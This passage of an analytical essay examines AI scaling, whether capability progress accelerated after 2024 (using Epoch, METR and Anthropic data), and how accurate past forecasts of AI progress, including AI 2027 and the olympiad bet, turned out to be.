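GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4o by 10 points, as much as Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But it looked poor because buyers compared it with the other models available in February 2025. Of these, o1 was 5.5 points ahead of it, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that month, was 3 points ahead. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model, and would have seen this as a disaster.

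If You is right, OpenAI foresaw that reasoning would succeed but misjudged the product it would get from scaling up, even though it could presumably predict GPT-4.5's loss quite well.

OpenAI then stopped making its main models larger for a while. According to Epoch's estimates, GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Another hundredfold step after GPT-4 would have taken about 10^27 FLOP, and the chips for it weren't available. By You's estimate, OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and such a run would have needed at least 200,000 of them, and probably more, for about three months. The company also needed chips to serve its customers and test new methods. A hundredfold increase in compute every two years requires tenfold annual growth, which You considers unrealistic. The same increase every three years requires slightly less than fivefold annual growth, about the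 rate the industry has managed.

Transformer reports that, for a time, using RL to train models to reason gave companies gains comparable to those from a larger pretraining run at a tiny fraction of the cost. Anthropic seems to have faced a similar choice. It held back a large model called Opus 3.5, reportedly because the improvement didn't justify the cost of running it, but used it to help train the smaller Sonnet 3.5. xAI, by contrast, put an exceptionally large training effort into Grok 4, which wasn't clearly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

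The forum commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI tried to scale up pretraining for two years and failed, then fixed its problems and released the accumulated improvements in 2026. gw presents this as the most natural reading of public information, not as an established fact. Both this explanation and a chip shortage could be true, and either would mean that the pause reflected conditions at the time rather than a limit on what pretraining could do.

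OpenAI's later models support that much. *A week of new models* describes GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, as the company's first model with a newly pretrained base since GPT-4.5, and Mowshowitz notes that the two have similar losses. Judged by loss alone, OpenAI took 14 months to match GPT-4.5, then moved well past it by the autumn. Bob McGrew, its former chief research officer, said in 2025 that pretraining was "just waiting for reasoning to catch up". He meant that companies would take the easy gains from reasoning until each further step there, as in pretraining, required a large multiple of compute.

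### Reasoning becomes part of scaling

Once a surprising method works, developers can measure how it responds to compute. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, did this for RL. They use an S-shaped curve instead of a power law, because the share of problems that a model solves can't exceed 100%:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

Here R is the pass rate after RL compute C, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling the method approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

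The formula distinguishes a method that learns fast from one that ends up better. In an invented example, two methods both start at 20% and have B equal to 1. The faster method makes half its gain in 1,000 GPU-hours and has a ceiling of 60%, while the slower one takes 4,000 GPU-hours to make half its gain but has a ceiling of 80%.

| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Quick method | Slow method |
|---|---|---|
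| 100 | 24% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 40% | 32% |
| 10,000 | 56% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 60% | 78% |

A laboratory that stopped at 1,000 GPU-hours would choose the wrong method, just as it might choose the wrong network design from small pretraining runs. With the fitted curve, it could predict the slower method's higher ceiling, provided it had run both methods long enough to estimate A. Khatri and colleagues ignore roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours of a run when they fit their curves. Beyond that point, they test the model every 100 training steps on 1,000 problems it hasn't trained on, with 16 attempts at each.

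The whole study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). The researchers found that longer chains of thought and larger batches of problems raised the performance that training could eventually reach but slowed the early gains. A larger starting model helped most. A large mixture-of-experts model overtook an 8-billion-parameter model while using one-sixth of the RL compute. This result is another reason to expect pretraining and RL to grow together.

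Forecasts from these curves don't yet reach as far as forecasts of loss. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the ceiling usually shows only late in training, after more compute than most researchers have, and that several groups therefore fit a simpler formula in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Both formulas fitted the existing data almost perfectly. Their extrapolations were highly reliable for mathematics up to twice the compute, but varied more for coding and planning. Delphi's developers, by comparison, forecast pretraining loss across a 300-fold gap in compute.

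Khatri and colleagues' test problems also come from the same source as the training problems. Forecasters can use the curve to estimate how many more such problems a model will solve, but not whether practice at mathematics will make it better at running a laboratory. Developers have some control over which abilities improve, because they choose what to train on. Pachocki, whom Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *An Alien Mind*, says OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research but gives priority to automating AI research. To predict which abilities will improve next, a forecaster now has to know what companies have chosen to train their models to do, as well as how much compute they have.

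## Has progress left its earlier trend since 2024?

Reasoning models raised scores sharply in late 2024, but that jump may not have changed the pace of later progress. If progress has continued at its old rate, the new trend runs parallel to the old one, and forecasters only have to adjust for the jump once. If the pace has changed, forecasts based on the old trend get worse every year. Models may also have kept improving much as before, while the tests came to favour whatever companies train for.

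Most measures have risen faster since 2024, and Anthropic's models seem to have been improving faster still since late 2025. The causes are harder to establish, partly because Anthropic keeps the best evidence secret.

### Four measures and eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a test of four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)
- METR's time horizon, on a logarithmic scale, so that steady doubling gives a straight line
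- an index that Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML, in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems

Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure. One was a single straight line, which represents steady progress. Another allowed breaks in the line, and a third used separate lines for reasoning models and all other models. The other five curved upwards, some only slightly. The steepest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date.

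A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still be useless for forecasting, so Epoch judged the curves by their predictions. For the ECI, it first fitted them to models released up to June 2024 and predicted the scores of models from the next six months. It then repeated the test, adding one model at a time, until it had used all the data. It also prepared the data in four different ways, partly because more frequent model releases can be mistaken for faster progress.

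On three of the measures, progress had clearly sped up, and the separate lines predicted best overall. Reasoning models started higher than other models and then improved two to three times as fast. On any one measure, several of the upward-bending curves predicted about as well as the separate lines, so the test can't show whether the pace is still rising. WeirdML was the exception, because a single straight line predicted its scores best.

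Epoch AI's public ECI scores show both a jump and a steeper slope. The table compares the scores of later models with a line extended from GPT-3.5 through Gemini 1.5 Pro, a leading model of May 2024.

| Model | Date | Score | Old line | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 | 118.6 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | 132.3 | 132.3 | 0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 135.9 | 1.0 |
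| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.2 | 137.1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | 141.6 | 2.0 |

By this calculation, o1 was one year ahead of the earlier trend. Eleven months later the best model was two years ahead, because scores had been rising about twice as fast as before. GPT-4.5, which had no reasoning stage, was almost exactly on the earlier trend.

The earlier trend is not very certain, though, because few benchmarks can usefully test both GPT-3.5 and the models of 2025. Epoch's uncertainty range for GPT-3.5's score runs from 104 to 122. If the true score was at the bottom of that range, scores were already rising by almost 13 points a year before reasoning models, the same rate as afterwards.

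The date of the change is uncertain too. In an earlier analysis, Epoch found that the best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, five months before OpenAI announced o1, and that the time horizon began to grow 40% faster in October 2024. Epoch also warns against taking the "reasoning" label too literally. Within a few months, companies began to use more RL and more compute per answer, and to have models write out their reasoning. Nearly all the leading models since then have all three features, so we can't tell from the fitted lines how much each contributed.

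### Tests that a computer can mark

The three measures that sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics problems. Companies have concentrated their reinforcement learning on these subjects, where answers can be checked, so the benchmarks resemble the training tasks more than most office work does.

Suppose a computer can check half of the work in a job, and the speed of progress doubles only on that half. Progress on the whole job is then 1.5 times as fast, but an index of checkable tasks shows a doubling.

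WeirdML is also a programming test that a computer can mark, so whether answers can be checked doesn't by itself explain why it showed no change. A model gets five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch suggests that these tight limits matter because companies haven't focused on training for them. If so, the faster progress may not extend even to all kinds of programming. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

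OpenAI's pretraining loss, which doesn't depend on practice at test-like problems, also fell unusually fast in 2026. The acceleration therefore probably isn't entirely an artefact of the benchmarks, although the fall in loss doesn't show how far it extends to other kinds of work.

### The time horizon reaches its limit

METR's chart has probably done more than any other to convince people that AI is speeding up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the time horizon now doubles about every four months, down from every seven. Its three examples, each about a year apart, are 4 minutes for Claude Opus 3, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

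These examples show fast growth, but they don't show that growth sped up after 2024. The horizon rose about 22-fold in the first year and 8-fold in the second. METR's range for Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours, so the second year's increase could be anywhere from 3-fold to 44-fold, which is either much smaller or much larger than the first year's.

The range is so wide because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's collection. To locate a model's 50% point, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails, and its longest tasks take people about 30 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could change an estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 hours. Longer tasks would help, but METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour to measure how long each task takes, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000.

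The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR changed its task collection in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raises the implied annual increase from 10-fold to 17-fold (METR, 2026). METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty. Both rates are far above the 3.3-fold annual increase implied by the older seven-month doubling time, so the change of tasks affects the estimated size of the acceleration more than whether there was one.

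The forum essay *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a sizeable share of companies' compute and they can no longer expand it so quickly. METR said only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, near the limit of what it could measure without new tasks, so METR's chart could hardly show whether growth had slowed with the next leading model.

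### Was Claude Mythos Preview another jump?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but didn't release it to the public. On the company's own version of the ECI, which isn't comparable with the public one, the model scored 5.8 points above a trend line that had been rising by 13.6 points a year, which put it about five months ahead.

Anthropic also estimated how much its pace had changed by fitting one line to its models up to a chosen breakpoint and another to the models after it. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the slope rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a factor of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28.

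The choice matters so much because a later break leaves less time for the same gain. Suppose that models follow the 13.6-point line until the break and then rise in a straight line to Mythos Preview's score:

| Where the old trend ends | Months until Mythos Preview | New slope (points a year) | Change in pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 12 | 19 | 1.4 times |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.4 | 29 | 2.2 times |
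| Opus 4.6 | 2 | 48 | 3.6 times |

The model's score is the same in every row. If an analyst puts the break just before an unusually good model, the new line will be steep. With so few models after the break, small differences in scores or dates also change its slope a lot. That is enough to explain why this simplified calculation doesn't reproduce Anthropic's 4.28.

Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Opus 4.7, which was only 1.0 point above the earlier trend line, within the margin of error. The earlier result still stands, since Mythos Preview was still the company's best model. But whatever lifted Mythos Preview above the line didn't immediately carry over to the next model.

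Benjamin Todd warns in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos is a single data point and may reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't keep repeating. In that case, the company would have brought some progress forward without changing the long-run pace.

Anthropic gave a different explanation. It said it could confidently attribute the gains it had identified to human research, and that the people responsible had confirmed in interviews that AI models gave them no significant help. It also said this was the evidence it could least support in public, because the details would help competitors, though outside reviewers saw more of those details. Human ideas and a larger training run could both have contributed, and the scores alone don't show how much each did.

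### METR's study of Anthropic

By the autumn, there were more models from which to estimate the trend. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models at "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

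Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's index. Its scores for Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of method, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

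METR offered two possible explanations for that lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were. If so, some of the apparent speed-up is the scores catching up with the models' ability, and Anthropic's doubling overstates progress in the field as a whole. Alternatively, Anthropic's competitors may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

Unreleased models also made a difference. The technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a speed-up of 1.7 times, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. According to The Indian Express, three of these finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone looking only at public models could still describe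 Mythos as a single step with no change of pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors.)

The unreleased models weaken the single-step explanation, but including them may also bias the comparison. Companies have their best models before they release them, so counting unreleased models only in the recent period makes recent progress look faster. METR's data did include one unreleased model from 2022, but if other older ones are missing, the true ratio is somewhat lower.

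METR said its estimate of the acceleration could be too high because the index favours tasks that are easy to check, or because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. It said the estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and the index had sometimes lagged behind models' effects on real work. METR's staff disagreed about how to interpret the evidence.

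Readers can't settle these disagreements themselves, because Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that this made METR's work harder to check but said the details could give others a roadmap for going faster. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than they would in an ordinary scientific dispute. METR takes no payment for such studies. Anthropic had little obvious reason to want a finding that its technology was becoming dangerous more quickly, although a fast-improving product would appeal to investors before the company's stock-market debut.

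Later data favor the lower of Anthropic's two April estimates. That estimate, which put the break in the trend at Opus 4.5, implied a speed-up of 1.86 times, and METR found almost the same figure after six months of further models. The other estimate was 4.28 times, and no speed-up near that size lasted. Progress at Anthropic therefore looks more like a line that became steeper in late 2025 than one isolated jump, with Mythos Preview somewhat above the line. For the field as a whole, the best description is a jump of about a year with the first reasoning models, followed by faster progress. Measurement problems could account for a good part of both speed-ups, but they would have to be very large and all err in the same direction to account for everything.

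### Compute, human ideas or help from AI?

METR was confident that training compute didn't cause the recent acceleration. Anthropic was still using more compute each year, and this still improved its models. But compute could explain a faster pace only if its growth had sped up, and METR found that it hadn't. This is the study's firmest conclusion about causes, though it applies only to Anthropic and the figures behind it aren't public.

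Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. According to IT之家, McCandlish added that some of these models advanced the state of the art, and that many of the recent gains came from better algorithms. The figure covers RL and other later training as well as pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A reply on the same page points out that the largest models, such as Mythos, could have used more, because the disclosure covers only "most" models.

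The disclosure is consistent with METR's conclusion but doesn't establish it. An upper limit on compute doesn't show how fast compute grew, since a company that went from 10^25 to 9 × 10^25 FLOP in a year would have increased its compute ninefold and still be under the limit. The disclosure is better evidence about efficiency. Other companies' largest runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP by 2025, so Anthropic reached the front of the field in 2026 without unusually large training runs, at least for most of its models. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who, writing in a personal capacity, also attributes a very large part of the acceleration to more efficient use of compute.

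McCandlish concluded that AI safety rules should apply at a lower compute threshold. Anthropic had supported a threshold of 10^26 FLOP for California's AI safety law, SB 53, but since June it has recommended 10^25, which would cover more of its own models.

Better methods may explain most of the speed-up, but that leaves open whether people or AI found them. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026 and that other causes had played a large part in late 2025. By that estimate, if Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be only about 1.2 times as fast as before without the extra help from AI.

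The evidence that Anthropic allowed METR to publish is indirect. In informal polls, staff who used the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. In March, the median answer for Mythos Preview had been about 4 times. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them quickly and one person's productivity isn't the same as the company's progress. Experiments also need compute, and researchers may have to wait for results however fast they write the code.

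Two estimates from the spring differ widely on how much productivity gains speed up progress. Anthropic thought that staff would need to be roughly 40 times as productive before overall progress doubled. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought that a fourfold gain would make progress 1.75 times as fast. If both relationships follow power laws, a 12-fold gain makes progress about 1.6 times as fast on Anthropic's estimate and 2.7 times on Greenblatt's. METR's doubling falls between them. However, the polls compare today's work with work without AI, whereas METR compares today's pace with that of a period when staff already had some help from AI. AI's contribution to the change should therefore be smaller than these numbers suggest.

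Records of code don't rely on people guessing their own productivity, but they have other flaws. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers added 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) put a similar figure into several standard economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. The calculation assumes that each line of code is as useful as before, and others at METR disagree with its conclusion. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

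Anthropic's researchers mostly used AI as an assistant. They told METR that it couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though they had seen early signs that it might soon. A researcher may choose a question, have a model write and run twenty experiments, and then notice the one that matters. No experiment would have happened without the researcher, who might have had time for only two without the model. No one could divide the credit cleanly between them, even with full access to the company's records. A better test would be to have comparable teams work for several months, some with the newest models and some without, and compare how much each team improved the next model.

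## How good have forecasts of AI progress been?

Fitting a curve to past progress is easier than predicting what will happen next. Since 2021 several groups have collected forecasts about AI, and enough time has passed to check many of them. The early forecasters badly underestimated how fast test scores would rise. People who made forecasts for 2025 came much closer on test scores but expected only about half the revenue that AI companies earned. Extending simple trend lines has worked fairly well, but somebody has to choose which trend to extend, and none of these trends predicted the famous mathematical proofs of 2026.

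### The MATH contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a website that pays professional forecasters for accuracy. The forecasters predicted the best AI score on each of four benchmarks every June through 2025. One benchmark, MATH, consists of math contest problems. According to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), the best system of 2021 solved 6.9% of them. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and more than 50% by 2025, and Steinhardt found the 2025 figure surprisingly high. Google's Minerva scored 50.3% in June 2022.

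Google published that result on the day the question closed. A day earlier, the record was about 7%, so the same forecast would have been too high instead of far too low. When one model can raise a score by 43 points, the accuracy of a forecast for a particular date depends heavily on luck.

The forecasters' other errors were smaller. They expected the best system to score 57.1% on MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects, and it scored about 68%. Progress was a little faster than they expected on understanding videos and a little slower on recognising images altered to fool the system.

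Hypermind's website limited how much uncertainty people could express, which made some forecasts look worse than they were. But Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and an interest in AI, for a forecast without that limit. The group gave only about a 25% chance that the MATH score would be above 50.3% in 2026. Minerva reached that score in 2022. Steinhardt suspects that most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse. At least one person told his team that MATH was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what AI could do.

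Forecasting went better the next year. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023 and explained his reasoning. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the MATH and MMLU results both fell well within his expected range, with MATH at 69.6%. He had also named most of the sources of improvement, though he forgot that larger models would train on more data. He ranks the public forecasting site Metaculus level with himself and puts Hypermind last, whose forecast again gave almost no probability to the actual MMLU score.

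### Experts and superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions. The table uses figures from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* to show the probability each group gave to what eventually happened.

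| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold medal in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Superforecasters and experts both thought AI would progress more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters were further off. Neither group was pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

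Experts did better on the AI questions, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 tournament questions with known answers.

### Forecasts for 2025

By the start of 2025, forecasters had watched AI systems master one benchmark after another. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* shows that a survey of 421 people that year produced much better forecasts than earlier ones.

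| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, expert baseline = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
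| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The revenue forecast was low partly because the survey gave respondents an old starting figure. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also underestimated growth, expecting revenue to double or triple when it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the true figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

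The respondents were mostly early-career people who expected AI to advance quickly. Half of them thought machines would outperform people at every task by 2030. Those who expected this before 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as well as those who expected it later. People can agree on next year's scores but disagree about how much they matter, so forecasting the scores well doesn't show who is right about the next decade.

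### The olympiad wager

Christiano and Yudkowsky bet on how well AI would do at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. In late 2021 Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would be able to win a gold medal by the end of 2025. Christiano gave an 8% chance of that, and a 4% chance that AI would be able to solve the hardest problem in any of the contests from 2022 to 2025.

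In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six problems at the International Math Olympiad, just enough for gold. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes a statement that OpenAI's model worked under the contestants' rules, with two 4.5-hour sessions and no tools or internet. Yudkowsky won his bet with Christiano, who confirmed the result, according to a comment on the bet's web page.

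Yudkowsky won the bet, although he had given an AI gold only a 16% chance, against Christiano's 8%. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, worked out beforehand how much credit the winner should get. Because Yudkowsky's probability was twice Christiano's, someone who had trusted the two equally should now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight, or 67% against 33%. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92 ÷ 84, or about 1.1, and Christiano's weight would have risen to only 52%. Even these changes may be too large, because each man had thought about the question for a few hours at most, and a quick guess about olympiad problems is a poor test of a theory of how technology develops.

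Christiano also said that if AI won a gold medal, he might raise his probability of a very fast takeoff from 30% to 50%. He didn't think a win would be much evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, since few people had invested in programs that prove theorems. He would change his mind less if AI won gold without solving the hardest problems.

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) explains that the problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad were unusually lopsided in difficulty. On a scale kept by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, five problems rated 25 or less and the sixth rated 50. Only one other olympiad since 2000 had so many problems at or below 25. Neither of the two models that won gold found the right answer to the sixth problem, let alone a proof. In a typical year, with two hard problems, the same models might have missed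 gold. Christiano had also warned that with four contests to try, an AI might get an easy one.

The people who built the winning model hadn't expected it either. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Alexander Wei of OpenAI recalls thinking gold was "really unlikely in 2025" when a colleague asked about the olympiad in Wei's first week at the company.

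### Extending METR's line

When METR introduced its time-horizon chart in March 2025, its headline estimate was that the horizon doubled every seven months. METR also said that the doubling time since 2024 might be three to five months, but *METR Time Horizons* points out that this faster estimate rested on only six models. The table projects both rates forward from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, whose horizon METR then put at about an hour.

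| Doubling time | February 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 hours | 4 hours |
| 3 to 5 months | 5 to 16 hours | 7 to 25 hours |
| METR's later measurement | 12 hours (range 5 to 66) | At least 16 hours |

A forecast based on the headline figure would have given a horizon only about a quarter as long as the one METR measured, while a forecast based on the six newest models would have been about right. Choosing between the long, well-supported trend and the short, recent one took judgement, and a careful forecaster in March 2025 could reasonably have chosen the long one.

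The trend also rests on few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 that are roughly 1.5 to 3.5 hours long. Many of them test cybersecurity and machine learning, skills that OpenAI has openly trained its models for.

### Grading *AI 2027*

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over programming at the start of 2027 and becomes far more capable than people by the end of that year. They considered 2027 the most likely year for this, but thought it more likely than not to take longer. The scenario contains enough numbers and dates for them to grade it as events unfold.

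*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the forecasters' first grading of their own predictions, found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted speed. They had predicted 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model got 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. The time horizon was either on schedule or a third too slow, because their published curve contained an error and didn't match their model. The 65% figure also depends on how they weighted the predictions. Seven of the 15 concerned compute, and a plain average of all 15 gives 75%.

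Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflects benchmarks and data centres. The speed-up that AI gives to research, which drives the whole scenario, had reached only 17% of the prediction. A reply, apparently from one of the scenario's authors, pointed out that AI companies' revenue had since risen above what *AI 2027* predicted.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the grade to between 70% and 90% in August. It acknowledged two clear mistakes about people and governments: China hadn't merged its AI projects into one national effort, and AI hadn't become a more prominent public issue in the survey chosen to track this.

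Then METR published its study of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used it to calculate that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. This part of the scenario had looked the weakest, but the result put it five months ahead of schedule. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been below 4% in even the boldest version of their own model. The estimate covers only one company, though, and depends on METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

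The *AI 2027* team's forecast dates have changed much more than the grades for its predictions. In December 2025, the team's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus had already declared, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, that human-level AI wasn't coming in 2027. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records that by April 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, the new update's forecasters all expected AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development.

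Christiano has also changed his mind. He now expects very rapid progress very soon and wants companies to pause, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*. Mowshowitz himself puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and thinks many people reacted to METR's report only because they had ignored months of similar evidence. Forecast dates for milestones like this are much less reliable than forecasts of next year's scores, because when growth may be speeding up, a small change in the estimated rate can move a date by years.

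### Does the progress show up in real work?

In November 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that these charts describe benchmarks, not the work people do. He cited data published by OpenAI and Google on how often AI succeeds at tasks their staff give it. Models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam had adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for unclear or impossible requests. Estimates based on METR's chart and general capability scores were 41 times too long for Google and 33 times too long for OpenAI, and *AI 2027* was off by a factor of more than 100.

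Part of the gap arises because METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer needs, while a specialist in the same area may be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for a tenfold difference would leave a three- or fourfold gap. If the horizon doubles every four months, real work would then lag the chart by seven or eight months, instead of about 20 without the adjustment.

A fixed delay wouldn't matter much to long-range forecasts, but Naam says the delay is growing. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's models could handle grew far more slowly than the charts predicted. This is the most important part of the objection but also the least certain, because even the faster trend predicts only one doubling in four months. Staff may also hand harder tasks to better models, which would lower the success rate even as the models improved.

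By the time of their update, which came out before Naam's essay, Lifland and colleagues had stopped relying mainly on time horizons. They said in August that nobody knows what time horizon would amount to full automation, and gave more weight to how much AI speeds up programmers. Naam has doubts about that evidence too, because Anthropic made METR remove the most persuasive parts of its report. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders can examine OpenAI's and Google's figures, which support Naam, more easily than Anthropic's, which support the faster forecasts.

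*Where's my ten minute AGI*, from Epoch's newsletter, points out that people still write their own emails, even though most emails take less than an hour to write and models have long had time horizons of more than an hour on METR's tasks. Its main explanation is that a time horizon measured on software may not apply to other work. The main evidence on the other side is that customers paid far more for AI in 2025 than optimistic forecasters expected, which is hard to explain if the models were good only at tests.

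### Wrong about the kind of change

Forecasters can misjudge what kind of change is coming as well as its size. Commenters on Christiano's olympiad post discussed specialised programs that would turn geometry into algebra or search for formal proofs, but general language models won gold by writing ordinary proofs in words. A forecaster could have given gold a high probability and still been following the wrong research.

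Broad predictions about the industry have a mixed record. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to judge and one as clearly wrong. The wrong one was that openly available models would fall away. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own one-year forecasts and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That 48% hit rate is hard to interpret without probabilities, since bold predictions should often miss.

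The biggest omission from these forecasts is the mathematics of 2026. Steinhardt's contest and the 2025 survey covered mathematics only through scores on fixed sets of problems with known answers. Neither covered whether AI would prove a famous conjecture. In August 2025 Epoch thought that the olympiad models had shown little creativity, and that their failure on the sixth problem ruled out only extremely rapid progress. Fifteen months later a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Mowshowitz's summary in *AI #196* suggests that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was astonished by that autumn's proofs.

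OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki came closest to a forecast. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*, when the company released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, he called recent progress "surprisingly slow" and promised "extremely significant improvements in the medium term". He was right that AI would improve, but he gave no number and didn't mention mathematics. A company executive also has reason to promise improvements regardless of the evidence.

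### Do trend lines beat experts?

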